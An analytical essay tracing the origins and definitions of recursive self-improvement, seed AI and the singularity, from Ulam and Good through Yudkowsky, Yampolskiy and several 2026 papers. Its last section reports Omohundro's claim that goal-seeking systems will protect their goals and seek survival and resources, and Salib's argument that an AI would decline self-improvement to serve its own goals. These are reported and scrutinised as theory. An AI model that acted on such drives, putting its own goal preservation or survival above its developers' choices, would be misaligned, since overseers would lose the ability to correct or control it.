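# Recursive self-improvement, seed AI and the technological singularity: what the terms mean and how rigorously they are defined

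## Where the terms come from and what a definition must settle

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system improves itself in ways that also make it better at improving itself further. A seed AI is a system designed to start this process. The technological singularity is a disputed name for what many writers expect to result: a point at which technological change becomes runaway, unpredictable or both. The terms usually appear together, and the title of Yampolskiy (2015), *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, links all three in a causal chain.

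The terms have separate origins. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam used "singularity" in print in 1958, in a remark about technology in general. The statistician I. J. Good published his best-known argument for an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky was writing about "seed AI" by 1998, and the term is central to his longer works of 2001 and 2002.

### One sentence about von Neumann

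In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, a memoir of his friend, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in how people live. Ulam wrote that these appeared to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form.

Ulam gave no date or mechanism for the singularity and did not mention intelligent machines, although he described von Neumann's unfinished theory of automata only three pages later. It is unclear whether "singularity" was his word or von Neumann's, because he put von Neumann's words in quotation marks in the preceding sentence but not in the sentence containing it. There is also reason not to rely on the exact phrasing, since Ulam (1957) told the physicist Robert Oppenheimer in a December 1957 letter that the first draft was "written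 in haste" and still uncorrected, though he expected to have time for changes.

In complex analysis, a function near a pole grows without bound, whereas near an essential singularity it comes arbitrarily close to every possible value. Taken literally, the metaphor describes a curve that stops settling toward any value, not one that rises to infinity. On the next page Ulam described von Neumann's way of forecasting from history as "a sort of analytic continuation", which in mathematics means extending a function beyond the region where it was first known. A singularity is a point that such an extension cannot reach. So the word may have been more about the limits of extrapolation than about explosive growth, but that is a guess about how two mathematicians talked.

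### Good's ultraintelligent machine

Good's idea is an argument, and one can check its steps. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opened with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. By an ultraintelligent machine Good meant one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The argument then runs:

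1. Suppose that an ultraintelligent machine exists. By definition it far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So the machine far surpasses every person at designing machines.
4. So it could design machines better than itself.
5. Those machines could design better ones again, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that leaves human intelligence far behind.

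The third step follows from the first two, and the fourth very nearly follows. People designed the first machine, so a far better designer should be able to design a better one, provided that a better design exists and people had not already come close to the limit of what is possible.

Good assumed the fifth step, writing "unquestionably" instead of giving an argument. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale, its successor scores 10 points more, the next 5 more, the next 2.5 more, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, as Good said, but none reaches 120. Each redesign could also take longer than the last. To get an explosion, Good needed a further premise about how fast improvements get harder compared with how fast the designer gets better, and he did not supply one.

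J. Storrs Hall's *Self-Improving AI* (2007) describes a similar gap for an AI that only equals a person. Hall supposes that people could, given enough time, build such an AI, and that it could then build another equal to itself. But there is "no logical implication" that either the AI or its human makers could improve themselves without limit. Good's machine, unlike Hall's, far surpasses its makers, so it could plausibly build one machine better than itself. Nothing in Good's definition guarantees that this second machine would surpass the first by as much as the first surpassed people.

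Good had published an earlier version of the argument that shows more clearly where he thought the difficulty lay. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) proposed starting with a machine that has the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the expense, one could probably build a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby, and for a small percentage more, that of the baby Newton. One would then educate this machine, teach it its own construction and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. At that stage Good expected an "explosive" development in science, which he defined in a note as far faster than in any science before. His 1965 version instead describes an explosion of intelligence, which is harder to observe than scientific progress.

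He also discussed a possible "ceiling". Machines might turn out to be fantastically useful for looking things up and still uninspired by the standards of gifted people. Good thought it "odds on" that this ceiling does not exist. But it is a ceiling below human genius, so it threatens the first step of the argument and has no bearing on the fifth. He came nearer to the fifth in another note, where he wondered whether a brain with too many neurons might run into insuperable problems of organisation, as firms and countries can. He preferred other explanations for the facts that had suggested this to him. An editor's comment printed at the end of the essay is closer still to the real difficulty: some problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time over them. (The editor was thinking of psychical research. The design of better minds would have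 been the more worrying example.)

Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine too early. In 1962 he guessed 1978, and in 1965 he thought one more likely than not to be built within the twentieth century. These errors are evidence against his estimate of how hard the first machine would be to build, but not against his reasoning about what it would do afterwards.

### Seed AI

Good's machine of 1965 designs other machines, whereas Yudkowsky's idea was a single system that rewrites itself. His *General Intelligence and Seed AI* dates from 2001, but the term "seed AI" is older. In September 1998 he announced on a mailing list a half-finished web document that had "The Art of Seed AIs" among its alternative titles (Yudkowsky 1998, *SITE: Coding A Transhuman AI*). A year later, when somebody on a list used the term dismissively, he replied that he had invented it (Yudkowsky 1999, *Re: AI*).

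The same reply defines a seed AI as one that understands its own source code and can rewrite both the code and its own architecture. It redesigns itself to be more intelligent, uses that intelligence to redesign itself again, and continues until it either reaches the limits of the available hardware or becomes intelligent enough to create nanotechnology. So even early on, "seed AI" did not mean growth without end.

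Yudkowsky (2002) gave the more formal definition in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, describing a seed AI as one "designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". This definition depends on what the builders intend, so a seed AI that never managed to improve itself would still be a seed AI. Yudkowsky also denied that this approach avoids the hard problem of building general intelligence. In his account, the benefits start only once the system has some intelligence to apply to itself, and true recursive self-improvement starts only once it has a good deal. At first, it would have to work on small parts of itself, using simple performance measures that its programmers supply.

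Later editors of the entry on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI and rationality, added a condition to the definition by writing that a seed AI rewrites its source code "without human intervention". The early stage that Yudkowsky described in 2002 arguably fails this condition, because programmers chose the tests.

### How three ideas became one story

The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge first connected Good's intelligence explosion to the word "singularity", which Ulam had used for something much broader. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, quoted Good's paragraph at length and called superhuman intelligence the essence of the Singularity. Yudkowsky (2001) added seed AI as the starting point. In a section of *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* headed "Seed AI and the Singularity", he described as his "default" scenario a single seed AI that improves itself, becomes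 superintelligent and develops extremely advanced technology about as fast as physics allows. He advised designers to prepare for a takeoff of weeks or hours as the cautious assumption, and he also thought a very rapid takeoff was the most likely outcome.

The finished story is that a seed AI improves itself, intelligence explodes, and a singularity follows. It contains at least three claims:

- A system that people design to improve itself actually does so.
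- Its gains feed on one another strongly enough to run away, where they might have petered out.
- A runaway in machine intelligence brings human affairs, as people have known them, to an end.

Someone who expects the shrinking series of 10, 5 and 2.5 points can accept the first and reject the second. Someone else can accept the first two but doubt the third, because very intelligent machines might still have to wait for factories to be built, experiments to finish and laws to pass. The later stages could also happen without the earlier ones. Ulam's singularity does not require AI, and Good suggested in 1962 that if machines did hit their ceiling, specially bred men and women might bring about an explosive development in science.

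Yudkowsky once separated these claims. The writer Max More had no doubt that human-level AI would arrive, but he did not believe it would lead immediately to drastically superhuman thinkers. Yudkowsky's reply, *Singularity Analysis* (1998), defined a "Transcend Point", where each gain in intelligence lets the AI improve the efficiency of its own code enough to produce another gain at least as large, or large enough to keep the reaction going. He placed a "Singularity Point" beyond it, where the gains also bring in more computing power. He wrote that the behaviour at the first point "is assumed" to carry the AI to the second. He also conceded that the process could stall, quite possibly at exactly the human level, though he thought an earlier stall more likely.

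The more careful later authors also keep the claims separate. In *Intelligence Explosion*, Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) considered three questions: how likely human-level AI is before 2100, how likely vastly superhuman AI is to follow, and what it would do to everything people value. Yampolskiy analysed limits on computation that would restrict recursive self-improvement.

Judging the three claims separately can change how likely the whole story seems. A reader who gives each claim an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all three together only about a 50% chance.

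### Four questions

AI companies, forecasters and legislators now use these terms, and in July 2026 Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI both said that the singularity had arrived. People need to agree on what would count as an instance before they can score a forecast or enforce a law that uses one of these terms. A usable definition has to answer four questions.

**What is the "self" that improves?** In Good's 1965 argument, each machine designs a better successor rather than improving itself, so the improvement is in the line of machines. In 1962, he had worried that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and had suggested letting it improve itself instead. He also remarked that if several machines communicated closely enough, it would be a matter of definition whether they were one machine or several. The same choice arises when a company's engineers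 use one AI model to help them build the next. Whether this counts as self-improvement depends on whether the self is the model, which has not changed, or the company, including its staff, which has been improving itself for years.

**On what measure does it improve?** Good's phrase "all the intellectual activities of any man" doesn't provide a scale for measuring improvement. In 1998, Yudkowsky separated three quantities: power (the computing resources available), efficiency (how much intelligence a given amount of power yields) and intelligence itself. A program that learns to do the same work on half the hardware has gained efficiency but not intelligence. Good's example of self-improvement was that his selfish machine might become larger, which is a gain in power. All of these are improvements, and it would be easy to report one as another.

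Improvement is recursive, and not merely repeated, only if the gain reaches whatever does the improving. A programmer who uses the same tool to speed up ten different programs has repeated an improvement ten times without improving the tool. Yudkowsky's example of a process that only looks recursive was the human brain. Genes give rise to an algorithm that optimises itself and then wires up the brain, so there are several stages of improvement, but the finished brain never goes back to rewrite the algorithm. He wrote that the series "isn't even circular".

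**What observation would show that it is or is not happening?** Good came close to specifying such an observation in 1962, when he predicted that medicine would make giant strides every month. His often-quoted 1965 paragraph has nothing comparable. Yudkowsky described a stall as a flattening curve of efficiency against intelligence, but added that a seed AI with just the wrong amount of computing power might stay at the human level for up to ten years before breaking through. A believer and a sceptic could therefore watch the curve stay flat for a decade without either having to change their mind. An operational definition, which specifies what to measure to tell whether the term applies, would need to name the quantity and say how long it can stay flat before the believer must concede.

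## What makes self-improvement recursive

Yudkowsky's point about the brain was that a gain has to improve whatever does the improving. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* generalizes this by dividing an improving process into an improver and a "content base", the stock of material the improver works on. In a weakly self-improving process, the improver stays about as intelligent as it was, and growth comes from the content, because each new piece makes the next one easier to add. In a strongly self-improving process, of which Yudkowsky knew no example in nature, better content also makes the improver more intelligent.

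He also described how the strong kind could begin. If programmers write an AI's memory system and the AI later rewrites part of it, the AI becomes partly the cause of its own memory. Anything that then makes it more intelligent, including the programmers' work on other parts, gives it a chance to rewrite the memory again. That second improvement need not lead to a third. While the AI has rewritten only a few small parts of itself, its contribution will be small compared with the programmers'.

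Recursion in this sense comes in degrees, and it doesn't determine how fast an AI improves. Suppose every round makes an AI 10% faster at research, but the next improvement is 20% harder to find. Each round improves the AI that does the next one, yet takes about 9% longer than the one before. If the first round takes 100 days, the tenth takes nearly 220. The entry *recursive self improvement* on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, claims that once an agent can improve its ability to improve itself, each step will yield exponentially more than the last, but this doesn't follow from recursion alone. Yudkowsky was more careful, writing that nobody could infer from the growth of human culture that a seed AI would grow at least exponentially early on, or at most exponentially later.

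### Yampolskiy's three grades

Yampolskiy distinguished three levels of software that changes itself. Some computer viruses rewrite their own code to escape detection. This is only self-modification, because the underlying algorithm stays the same. A genetic algorithm, which breeds and selects candidate solutions, improves by tuning parameters against a fixed measure of fitness, but it slows down after finding the easy gains. Yampolskiy reserved "recursive" for a system that also "gets better at getting better" and could replace its original algorithm with a completely different one several times.

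He illustrated the difference with computer memory. A system that engineers a faster type of memory has become better at improving itself, while one that buys more memory has only improved its performance. The distinction is not always clear, because a system that improves itself by running experiments may be able to run more of them with the memory it buys, and so improve itself faster.

A bigger problem is that Yampolskiy also made runaway improvement part of the definition. He wrote that a true recursive self-improver would in theory escape diminishing returns, and that its improvements would become more substantial with time. Under this definition, whether recursive self-improvement leads to a runaway is no longer an open question. He did not use the definition consistently, though. A few pages later he classed recursive systems by how many improvements they can achieve, with a single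 fundamental improvement as the most trivial case, and allowed that some upper bound might limit them all. This looser usage is more useful because it leaves the size and number of the gains to be investigated.

Yampolskiy also noted that "improvement" is hard to establish for general-purpose software. A sorting program is better if it sorts faster, but when a general system gets better at proofs and worse at conversation, whether it has improved depends on how much weight someone gives each ability.

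### Five cases

An optimising compiler translates a program into machine code that runs faster. The compiler is also a program, so it can compile its own source. Yampolskiy imagined a gain of perhaps 20% on the first pass, 3% on the second, and soon nothing. Even this is too optimistic for an ordinary compiler. The faster compiler applies the same optimisations as the slow one, so compiling the same source again should produce the same machine code, and the gain stops after one pass. A series of shrinking gains needs a tool that works on its own optimised output and finds things it missed. Compiling itself makes the compiler faster but no better at finding optimisations, which is the ability that would have to grow for self-improvement to be recursive.

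Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko came closer. It worked by heuristics, or rules of thumb, and these could modify heuristics too, so the improver and what it improved were both made of rules. If the self is that pool of rules, Eurisko had a recursive structure, but it did not achieve the lasting gains that this structure was supposed to bring. Hall ranked Eurisko and its predecessor AM as the nearest anyone had come to the kind of learning that researchers wanted, yet both stopped making progress. Yudkowsky admired Eurisko's design and thought the field had been wrong to treat the program as a failed hypothesis rather than reuse its parts, although he added that its results were controversial and perhaps mildly exaggerated.

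Yampolskiy classed "learning to learn" as ordinary rather than recursive self-improvement, because one component optimises another. For example, a student who discovers that self-testing works better than rereading has used their judgement to improve their study habits, but the judgement itself hasn't changed. If the student then starts trying each new method on half their subjects, compares the marks, and keeps this way of choosing methods, their judgement has improved too, and they should find better methods sooner. This is recursion if the self is the student's whole way of studying, though it probably doesn't last long, since the student's brain stays the same. Hall observed that people do not experience runaway feedback of this kind.

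The fourth case is a company whose AI model writes code for the company's next model. The model's own weights (the numbers fixed in training) do not change while it works, so this counts as recursive self-improvement only if the "self" is the whole laboratory, including its staff. Yampolskiy called improvement by such mixed teams "indirect" recursive improvement, and doubted that it could be called *self*-improvement while the scientists themselves remained unenhanced. The same split persists in current usage. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) quotes Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic on a "maximalist" version, in which an AI is smart enough to design its own successor autonomously, and a "prosaic" one, in which laboratories become more productive and the gains compound.

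The prosaic version meets Yudkowsky's criterion if each new model helps develop the next one and reduces the resources that development requires. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) treats researchers and AI agents as one system but counts human effort and machine computation separately, because one can fall while the other rises. If one improvement takes 1,000 researcher-hours and a million machine-hours, and the next comparable one takes 700 and three million, the laboratory has become more efficient in its use of human work and less efficient in its use of machine time. The second improvement still arrives sooner if people are the bottleneck.

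The AI's share of the work does not show how much of the progress comes from the AI. In one of the stages that Yudkowsky listed in 2002, the AI has taken over a significant portion of the programmers' work, but overall progress still comes almost entirely from the programmers' creativity. A laboratory at that stage could truthfully report that AI writes most of its code.

Yudkowsky used human civilisation as an example of *weak* self-improvement. Knowledge accumulates because knowing things makes it easier to learn more, but the brains that do the learning have stayed essentially constant. This classification depends on treating the brain as the improver and everything else as content. The research community also produced writing, statistics and computers, which changed how it does research. If the improver is the whole community, including its instruments and libraries, then its products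 do improve its ability to make further improvements.

### Hall's threshold

Hall took the community as the unit when answering a question about the limits of self-improvement. Some AI researchers speak of a "bootstrap fallacy". They concluded that no machine can improve itself without limit, because for decades every program meant to improve itself had stalled at a disappointing level. Hall agreed that this was clearly true of the machines people had built, but asked whether it was true of all possible machines. He borrowed an idea from the theory of computation. A computer with a few basic abilities is universal, meaning that with enough time and memory it can compute whatever any other computer can. Hall suggested that learning might have a similar threshold, a level of capability at which a program can go on improving itself without limit. He called this hypothetical capability "universality".

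Hall's point about equals matters because a mind that can build only its equal starts a line that continues forever but never improves. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, John von Neumann described a critical size for machines that build machines, below which each generation degenerates and above which each can produce something more complex than itself. A mind that can build only its equal is exactly at that threshold.

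Hall distinguished how fast a mind thinks from what it is able to think of. He estimated that ten years after the first human-level AI, hardware of the same cost would run it a thousand times as fast, letting it read a book in a second and take a college course in ten minutes. It would look superhuman but might still think of nothing that a patient person could not. He illustrated the distinction with chimpanzees, which will never build even a chimp-level AI, no matter how long they work on it.

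The case against universality rests partly on such examples, since no individual animal or person has been observed to improve itself without limit. Hall's other argument against it is that a learner must favour some hypotheses over others to learn quickly, but the more strongly it favours them, the narrower it becomes and the more likely it is to get stuck. He countered that if search always stalled as complexity grew, evolution should have stopped at single-celled life. He found the scientific community a more persuasive counterexample. Individual scientists age, forget and become set in their ways, but the community can try many biases and eventually find one that fits, and science has no visible upper bound on what it can learn. A machine with human-level intelligence could be copied until the copies formed a scientific community. Hall therefore concluded that universality is possible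 and that human-level intelligence is enough to reach it.

This is a fair answer to the claim that self-improvement *must* stall, but it does not show that an explosion would follow. The lack of a visible ceiling over a few centuries is weak evidence that there is none. More importantly, universality concerns only what a process can eventually achieve, and a universal learner might need ten times as long for each step as for the one before. Hall expected a fairly slow takeoff because a community of AIs at the level of research scientists would have to exist first.

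One of his reasons for expecting delay now looks wrong. He predicted that early human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers", but *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) reports that current AI has ported a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. The paper also makes a point that the argument about equals leaves out, which is that AI systems no better than people at AI research could still speed it up considerably, because there could be more of them and they could run faster. Copying such systems does not make them more capable, but many fast copies might find an improvement that does.

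### Definitions from 2026

Genewein and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, define recursive self-improvement broadly, as AI helping with its own research and development so that the resulting systems can help even more. They distinguish three mechanisms by analogy with human history:

- **Genetic** improvement changes the design: code, learning algorithms, chips. The human counterpart is biological evolution.
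- **Memetic** improvement works through reusable products of thought, such as tools, proofs, notes and training data. Its counterpart is culture.
- **Cooperative** improvement comes from specialisation, which frees resources that the group can reinvest in further specialisation. Einstein, they remark, could not have derived general relativity if he had had to farm or hunt for his food.

Civilisation easily meets this standard, since human capabilities grew in the recent past through culture and the division of labour. Two of the three varieties are what Yudkowsky called weak and contrasted with true recursive self-improvement. Genewein and colleagues can say that non-autonomous loops are arguably already running, for instance in AI-assisted chip design, but because the definition is broader, this claim is much less startling than it would have been under the older ones.

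Sunehag, also at Google DeepMind, has a stricter test that looks at results. Call successive versions of a system $r_0, r_1, r_2$ and so on. Let $w_t(q)$ be the least work that version $r_t$ needs to produce an improvement of size $q$ over the system doing the improving. There is "positive recursive gain" when $r_t$ really helped to produce $r_{t+1}$ and

$$w_{t+1}(q) < w_t(q),$$

or when the new version can make a larger improvement with the same resources. Recursive self-improvement is a chain of such gains from one generation to the next, under a fixed evaluator, a fixed boundary around the system and a fixed way of counting work.

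The condition about size prevents a false positive. If version 2 of a chess program needs less work than version 1 to reach master strength, that may only be because it started closer. Version 2 must need less work to improve on itself than version 1 needed to improve on itself by the same amount. The self-compiled compiler fails this test because, once it is 20% faster, it cannot make itself another 20% faster, however much work it does.

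Sunehag's criterion does not imply endless growth. If the first improvement takes 1,000 steps, and improvements stay the same size, the number of steps per improvement can fall at most 999 times. A system can also satisfy the criterion for a while without much intelligence. One of Sunehag's examples is a procedure that looks up words in an unsorted catalogue and, as it searches, splits the entries into groups that it keeps. Later searches start from those groups, so for a chosen number of rounds each round takes less work than the one before. Conversely, progress can speed up without any recursive gain. Sunehag cites a finding by the economist Bloom and colleagues that research productivity has fallen in a range of industries while research effort has risen. A civilisation can advance faster by using more people and machines, even as each comparable advance takes more work.

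Two 2026 surveys focus instead on which part of the system changes. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi et al., 2026) distinguishes local improvement, which lasts for only one task, from persistent adaptation, which the system carries into later tasks. It reserves "recursive development" for changes to the procedures that generate, evaluate or admit future updates. Its example of an undecided case is a coding agent that rewrites the program organising its own work and then scores better on benchmarks. The change lasts, but it is recursive only if it affects how the agent makes its next changes, and a higher benchmark score does not show whether it does.

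Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, make the same idea more exact with three letters. The policy $h$ is how the system does its tasks. The inductive bias $B$ covers the choices that govern how it learns $h$, such as which examples to train on. The update function $U$ is the procedure for revising $B$. In each cycle the system learns a new policy from experience $E$, and then uses feedback $F$ to revise the rest:

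$$h_{t+1} = \mathcal{A}_{B_t}(h_t, E_{t+1})$$

$$(B_{t+1}, U_{t+1}) = U_t(B_t, h_{t+1}, F_{t+1})$$

Here $\mathcal{A}_{B_t}$ is the learning process under the current bias. $U_t$ produces its own replacement, so the notation doesn't need a fourth letter for a process that revises $U$, a fifth for one that revises that process, and so on.

Pu and colleagues apply this to a coding agent that keeps submitting untested patches. The agent might give itself a standing instruction to run the tests first, which changes $h$. It might change its rule for picking training examples so that later versions see more corrected mistakes of this sort, which changes $B$. Or it might change how it devises such rules, replacing a simple adjustment based on failure counts with a search over several candidates, and use the new procedure from then on. Only this last change makes the process recursive. Promptbreeder,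 which evolves prompts along with the "mutation prompts" that rewrite them, does not qualify because a fixed procedure governs how the mutation prompts change.

The scheme works neatly for systems built of separate parts. In many current systems, though, a single language model fills every role, so better weights would improve the coding, the choice of examples and the search for new rules at once, even if no one had edited a procedure. In such cases, Pu and colleagues recommend identifying the shared component's effect on each role separately, which is sensible but probably laborious.

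Pu and colleagues define recursive self-improvement by structure and Sunehag defines it by results, so each definition can include cases that the other excludes. An agent that revises its update function and reuses it, aiming at lasting gains but getting none, meets Pu and colleagues' definition but not Sunehag's. The catalogue search meets Sunehag's for as long as each round takes fewer resources than the last, but it doesn't meet Pu and colleagues' because its search procedure never changes.

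### AlphaZero, recursive or not

The disagreement also applies to AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. Its neural network suggests moves and judges positions, and a search guided by the network finds better moves than the network would alone. Training then teaches the network to match what the search found, and the improved network guides the next search. By repeating this, AlphaZero reached superhuman play in chess, shogi and Go.

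Genewein and colleagues use AlphaZero to illustrate memetic self-improvement, because each generation's output becomes the next generation's training data while the "genetic" setup stays fixed. Pu and colleagues exclude standard reinforcement learning, the family of trial-and-error methods to which AlphaZero belongs, because people choose the learning rule and the system never revises it. Yampolskiy would presumably exclude AlphaZero too, since it never replaces its algorithm. AlphaZero partly meets Yudkowsky's original criterion, because the network helps produce its own training data, so a better network improves part of the process that trains it, though only for board games.

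Applying Sunehag's test would require measuring whether a later network can make a comparable further gain with less computation than an earlier one needed. Later networks could do this for a time, but not indefinitely, because a program close to perfect play has little left to gain.

These writers can all agree about how AlphaZero works and still define recursive self-improvement differently. Someone who says it has existed since AlphaZero and someone who says it has never happened may both be right by their own definitions.

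### Whose self?

Other definitions depend on how much of the development work people still do. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* describes a five-level scale that researchers in China proposed in September 2026, in a paper about "the last AI built by humans". At the lower levels, people lead the development. At the higher levels, AI systems increasingly find their own weaknesses and decide how to address them, and eventually they improve their own methods of improvement. Kayla Blomquist of the University of Oxford pointed out that such a gradual handover may never produce an obvious last model built by humans.

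A single scale of this sort combines how much a system can change with how far it runs the loop unaided. Gong and colleagues treat these as separate dimensions and warn that they need not rise together. An automatic tuner can run all night unsupervised but adjust only a few numbers, while a laboratory's AI might propose deep changes to its own improvement procedure but wait for a person to approve each one. Pu and colleagues would count the laboratory's AI as recursive, since their definition permits human approval, but it is hard to say which of the two systems deserves the higher level.

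The researcher Ajeya Cotra's milestones, which Cunningham also quotes, measure only the human contribution, by imagining a field without people. AI reaches "adequacy" in a field once output without people would be more than zero. It reaches "parity" when removing the AIs would slow progress more than removing the people, and "supremacy" when removing the people would raise productivity. A field could pass all three milestones even if its AI never changed itself.

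Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, rejects the idea that AI will start generating better and better AIs by itself. He told Live Science that self-improving programs are decades old, citing evolutionary computation and reinforcement learning. He also argued that a system cannot recursively self-improve unless it can enhance its own training and hardware and test the results exhaustively in real-world settings. AI systems depend on people and physical infrastructure for all of this, so in his view they do not recursively improve themselves.

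Genewein and colleagues explain in a footnote that by "self" they mean only that the process refers back to itself, with no further philosophical implications, and that they would be content with "recursive auto-improvement". Yampolskiy had already suggested in 2015 that RSI could stand for "recursive source-code improvement", since a system that rewrites most of its code several times keeps little of its original self.

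The structural reading resolves the puzzle about identity, but it does not fully answer Bentley's complaint that the loop runs through people and factories outside the system. Answering that requires choosing a boundary for the system and keeping to it. If the system is the model alone, most of what Bentley lists lies outside it. If it is the laboratory, the training and much of the testing are inside, but the chip factories are not. If it is the whole industry, nearly everything is inside, but the claim is then that an industry uses its products to make better products, which computer makers have done for decades.

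Bentley's conditions are stricter than recursion requires. A system that can revise its methods but not its chips may still get better at revising its methods, until its chips prevent further gains. Yudkowsky allowed for such a stopping point in his 1999 definition of seed AI. A-Evolve-Training, which Live Science cites as a limited example of recursive self-improvement, is a more doubtful case. Over four rounds, it tried different training techniques on a 30-billion-parameter language model, whose benchmark performance rose modestly. It also used the results of each round to change how it approached the next experiments. The model's higher scores are not evidence of recursion unless that model also does the research. The changes in approach could be evidence if they made later gains easier to find.

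## Omohundro's account of self-improving systems

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro asked what a system would become if it could rewrite itself, whereas Yudkowsky, Sunehag, and Pu and colleagues tried to say what makes self-improvement recursive. Omohundro argued that systems with very different designs and goals would come to behave alike.

Omohundro (2007), in *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk*, described problems with human-written software, citing an overflow error that blew up a $500 million rocket and an estimate that programmers produce about nine lines of working code a day. He concluded that people should not write software, and proposed that a "self-improving system" do it for them. Such a system has formal models of its own program, its programming language, the logic it reasons in and the hardware it runs on. It can write and run code for some class of problems,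 learn from watching itself run, reason about possible changes to itself, and change every part of itself to improve its performance. Omohundro said that no such system existed, but that he knew of at least five groups trying to build one.

Omohundro's definition concerns only what a system is able to do, unlike Yudkowsky's definition of seed AI and Sunehag's test. "Every part" includes the part that reasons about changes, so a system that meets the definition could improve itself recursively. But it could also make one change, find nothing else worth changing, and still meet the definition.

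Omohundro did not use "seed AI" or "recursive self-improvement" in either of his 2007 talks, or in the abstract of the accompanying paper, *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (Omohundro, 2007). The keywords of *The Basic AI Drives*, which he wrote for the first conference on artificial general intelligence, include "Self-Improving Systems" but neither term (Omohundro, 2008). In both talks he quoted Good on the intelligence explosion, and both times he treated the claim as conditional. In San Francisco, he said that if Good's words were "even remotely true", people would have to think very carefully about how they developed the technology (Omohundro, 2007, *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*).

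His own argument doesn't need an explosion. It runs:

1. Improving itself makes all of a system's later actions more effective, so a system with a goal will tend to improve itself.
2. In doing so it will look for "vulnerabilities" and remove them. These are patterns of choice that use up its resources and bring it nothing by its own standards.
3. A system without vulnerabilities acts as if it maximises expected utility. That is, it acts as if it scores every outcome, weights each score by the outcome's probability, and picks the action with the highest total.
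4. Whatever its goal, a system like this will tend to protect that goal and to seek efficiency, survival, resources and new methods.

### Why a goal would lead to self-improvement

Omohundro told his Stanford audience that as AI grows more powerful, "*any* AI will want to become self-improving". "Want" here means that the system's goal, together with what it can predict, favours self-improvement, and it need not imply feelings.

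Omohundro's "any" is too strong, because improvement takes time. For example, a chess program might be able to stop playing for ten days and come back 5% better. If it has 1,000 days ahead, it should stop, because it would get the equivalent of 990 × 1.05, or about 1,040, days of play at its old standard. If it has only 100 days, it would get the equivalent of 94.5 and should keep playing. The break-even point is 210 days. A system has much less reason to improve itself when its goal has a short deadline or when it is already hard to improve.

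If there is even a 5% chance that the rewritten program no longer has chess as a goal, the expected gain over 1,000 days disappears, since 95% of 1,040 is less than 1,000. In *AGI-08 Talk*, given in March 2008, Omohundro (2009) called self-modification "very sensitive" because a change that subtly altered a system's goals would make it act badly, by its present standards, for the rest of its existence. He expected such systems to study themselves and spell out their goals before changing anything.

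The legal scholar Peter Salib turned this danger into an objection in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), arguing that a more capable AI threatens the AI that made it for the same reasons it threatens people. Suppose a program gets credit only for the paper clips it makes itself, and it copies this objective into a more capable successor. The successor gets credit only for its own paper clips, so the two compete for steel, and the original will probably lose. If the goal covered all the paper clips in the world, this conflict would not arise, but the original would still have to make sure that training gave the successor that goal. Salib argued that most of the difficulty remains even when an AI modifies its own code.

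The outcome then depends on the order in which an AI gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk, and aligning the improved version with its present goals. An AI that can improve itself before it recognises the risk may go ahead, but one that recognises the risk and cannot yet align a successor has reason to wait. Salib thought an AI would more likely wait, because roughly human intelligence is enough to recognise the risk, while people have found alignment hard to solve. He predicted that AI would plateau at about the human level, "at least if AIs have their way".

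That condition limits how far the prediction applies to current AI, since companies decide whether to train a better model. Salib also had to explain why individual AIs that preferred to wait would not race one another anyway, as people do. He relied on findings in game theory which suggest that AIs can cooperate more easily than people can. This seems to be the weakest part of his case, but he needs much less than that to show that an AI able to improve itself won't necessarily do so. Omohundro's premise holds when the gain is large, the time ahead is long and the system can check that its goal will survive the change.

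### Driving in circles

Omohundro's simplest example of a vulnerability is an agent that prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley. Suppose each drive costs $10, and the agent always likes the next city enough to pay. It starts in Palo Alto with $300, drives to San Francisco, then to Berkeley, then back to Palo Alto, and now has $270. Its preferences have not changed, so it keeps driving the same loop, and after ten loops it has no money left.

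To stop driving in circles, the agent has to change at least one preference. If it reverses its preference for Palo Alto over Berkeley, it will settle in Berkeley. If it reverses its preference for Berkeley over San Francisco, it will settle in San Francisco, and if it reverses its preference for San Francisco over Palo Alto, it will stay in Palo Alto. The theory doesn't favour any of these changes over the others. An agent with circular preferences doesn't yet have a utility function to protect, and the one it ends up with may depend on which preference it happens to reverse.

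Inconsistent beliefs can cost money as well. Suppose an agent thinks that a horse has a 60% chance of winning and also a 60% chance of not winning. It will pay 60 cents each for two tickets, one worth $1 if the horse wins and the other worth $1 if it doesn't. It has then spent $1.20 and will collect $1 whatever happens. Economists call this a Dutch book, and Omohundro spoke of "Dutch bets".

Evolution also removes such faults, but only where they cause trouble. Omohundro recalled a male bird that mistook its reflection in a shiny car bumper for a rival and flew at it for hours every day for a month. If its ancestors had lived among such bumpers, natural selection would have removed this fault. A system that can inspect its own design could find a fault before it caused trouble, so Omohundro expected self-improving systems to come closer than people do to the economists' ideal of rationality.

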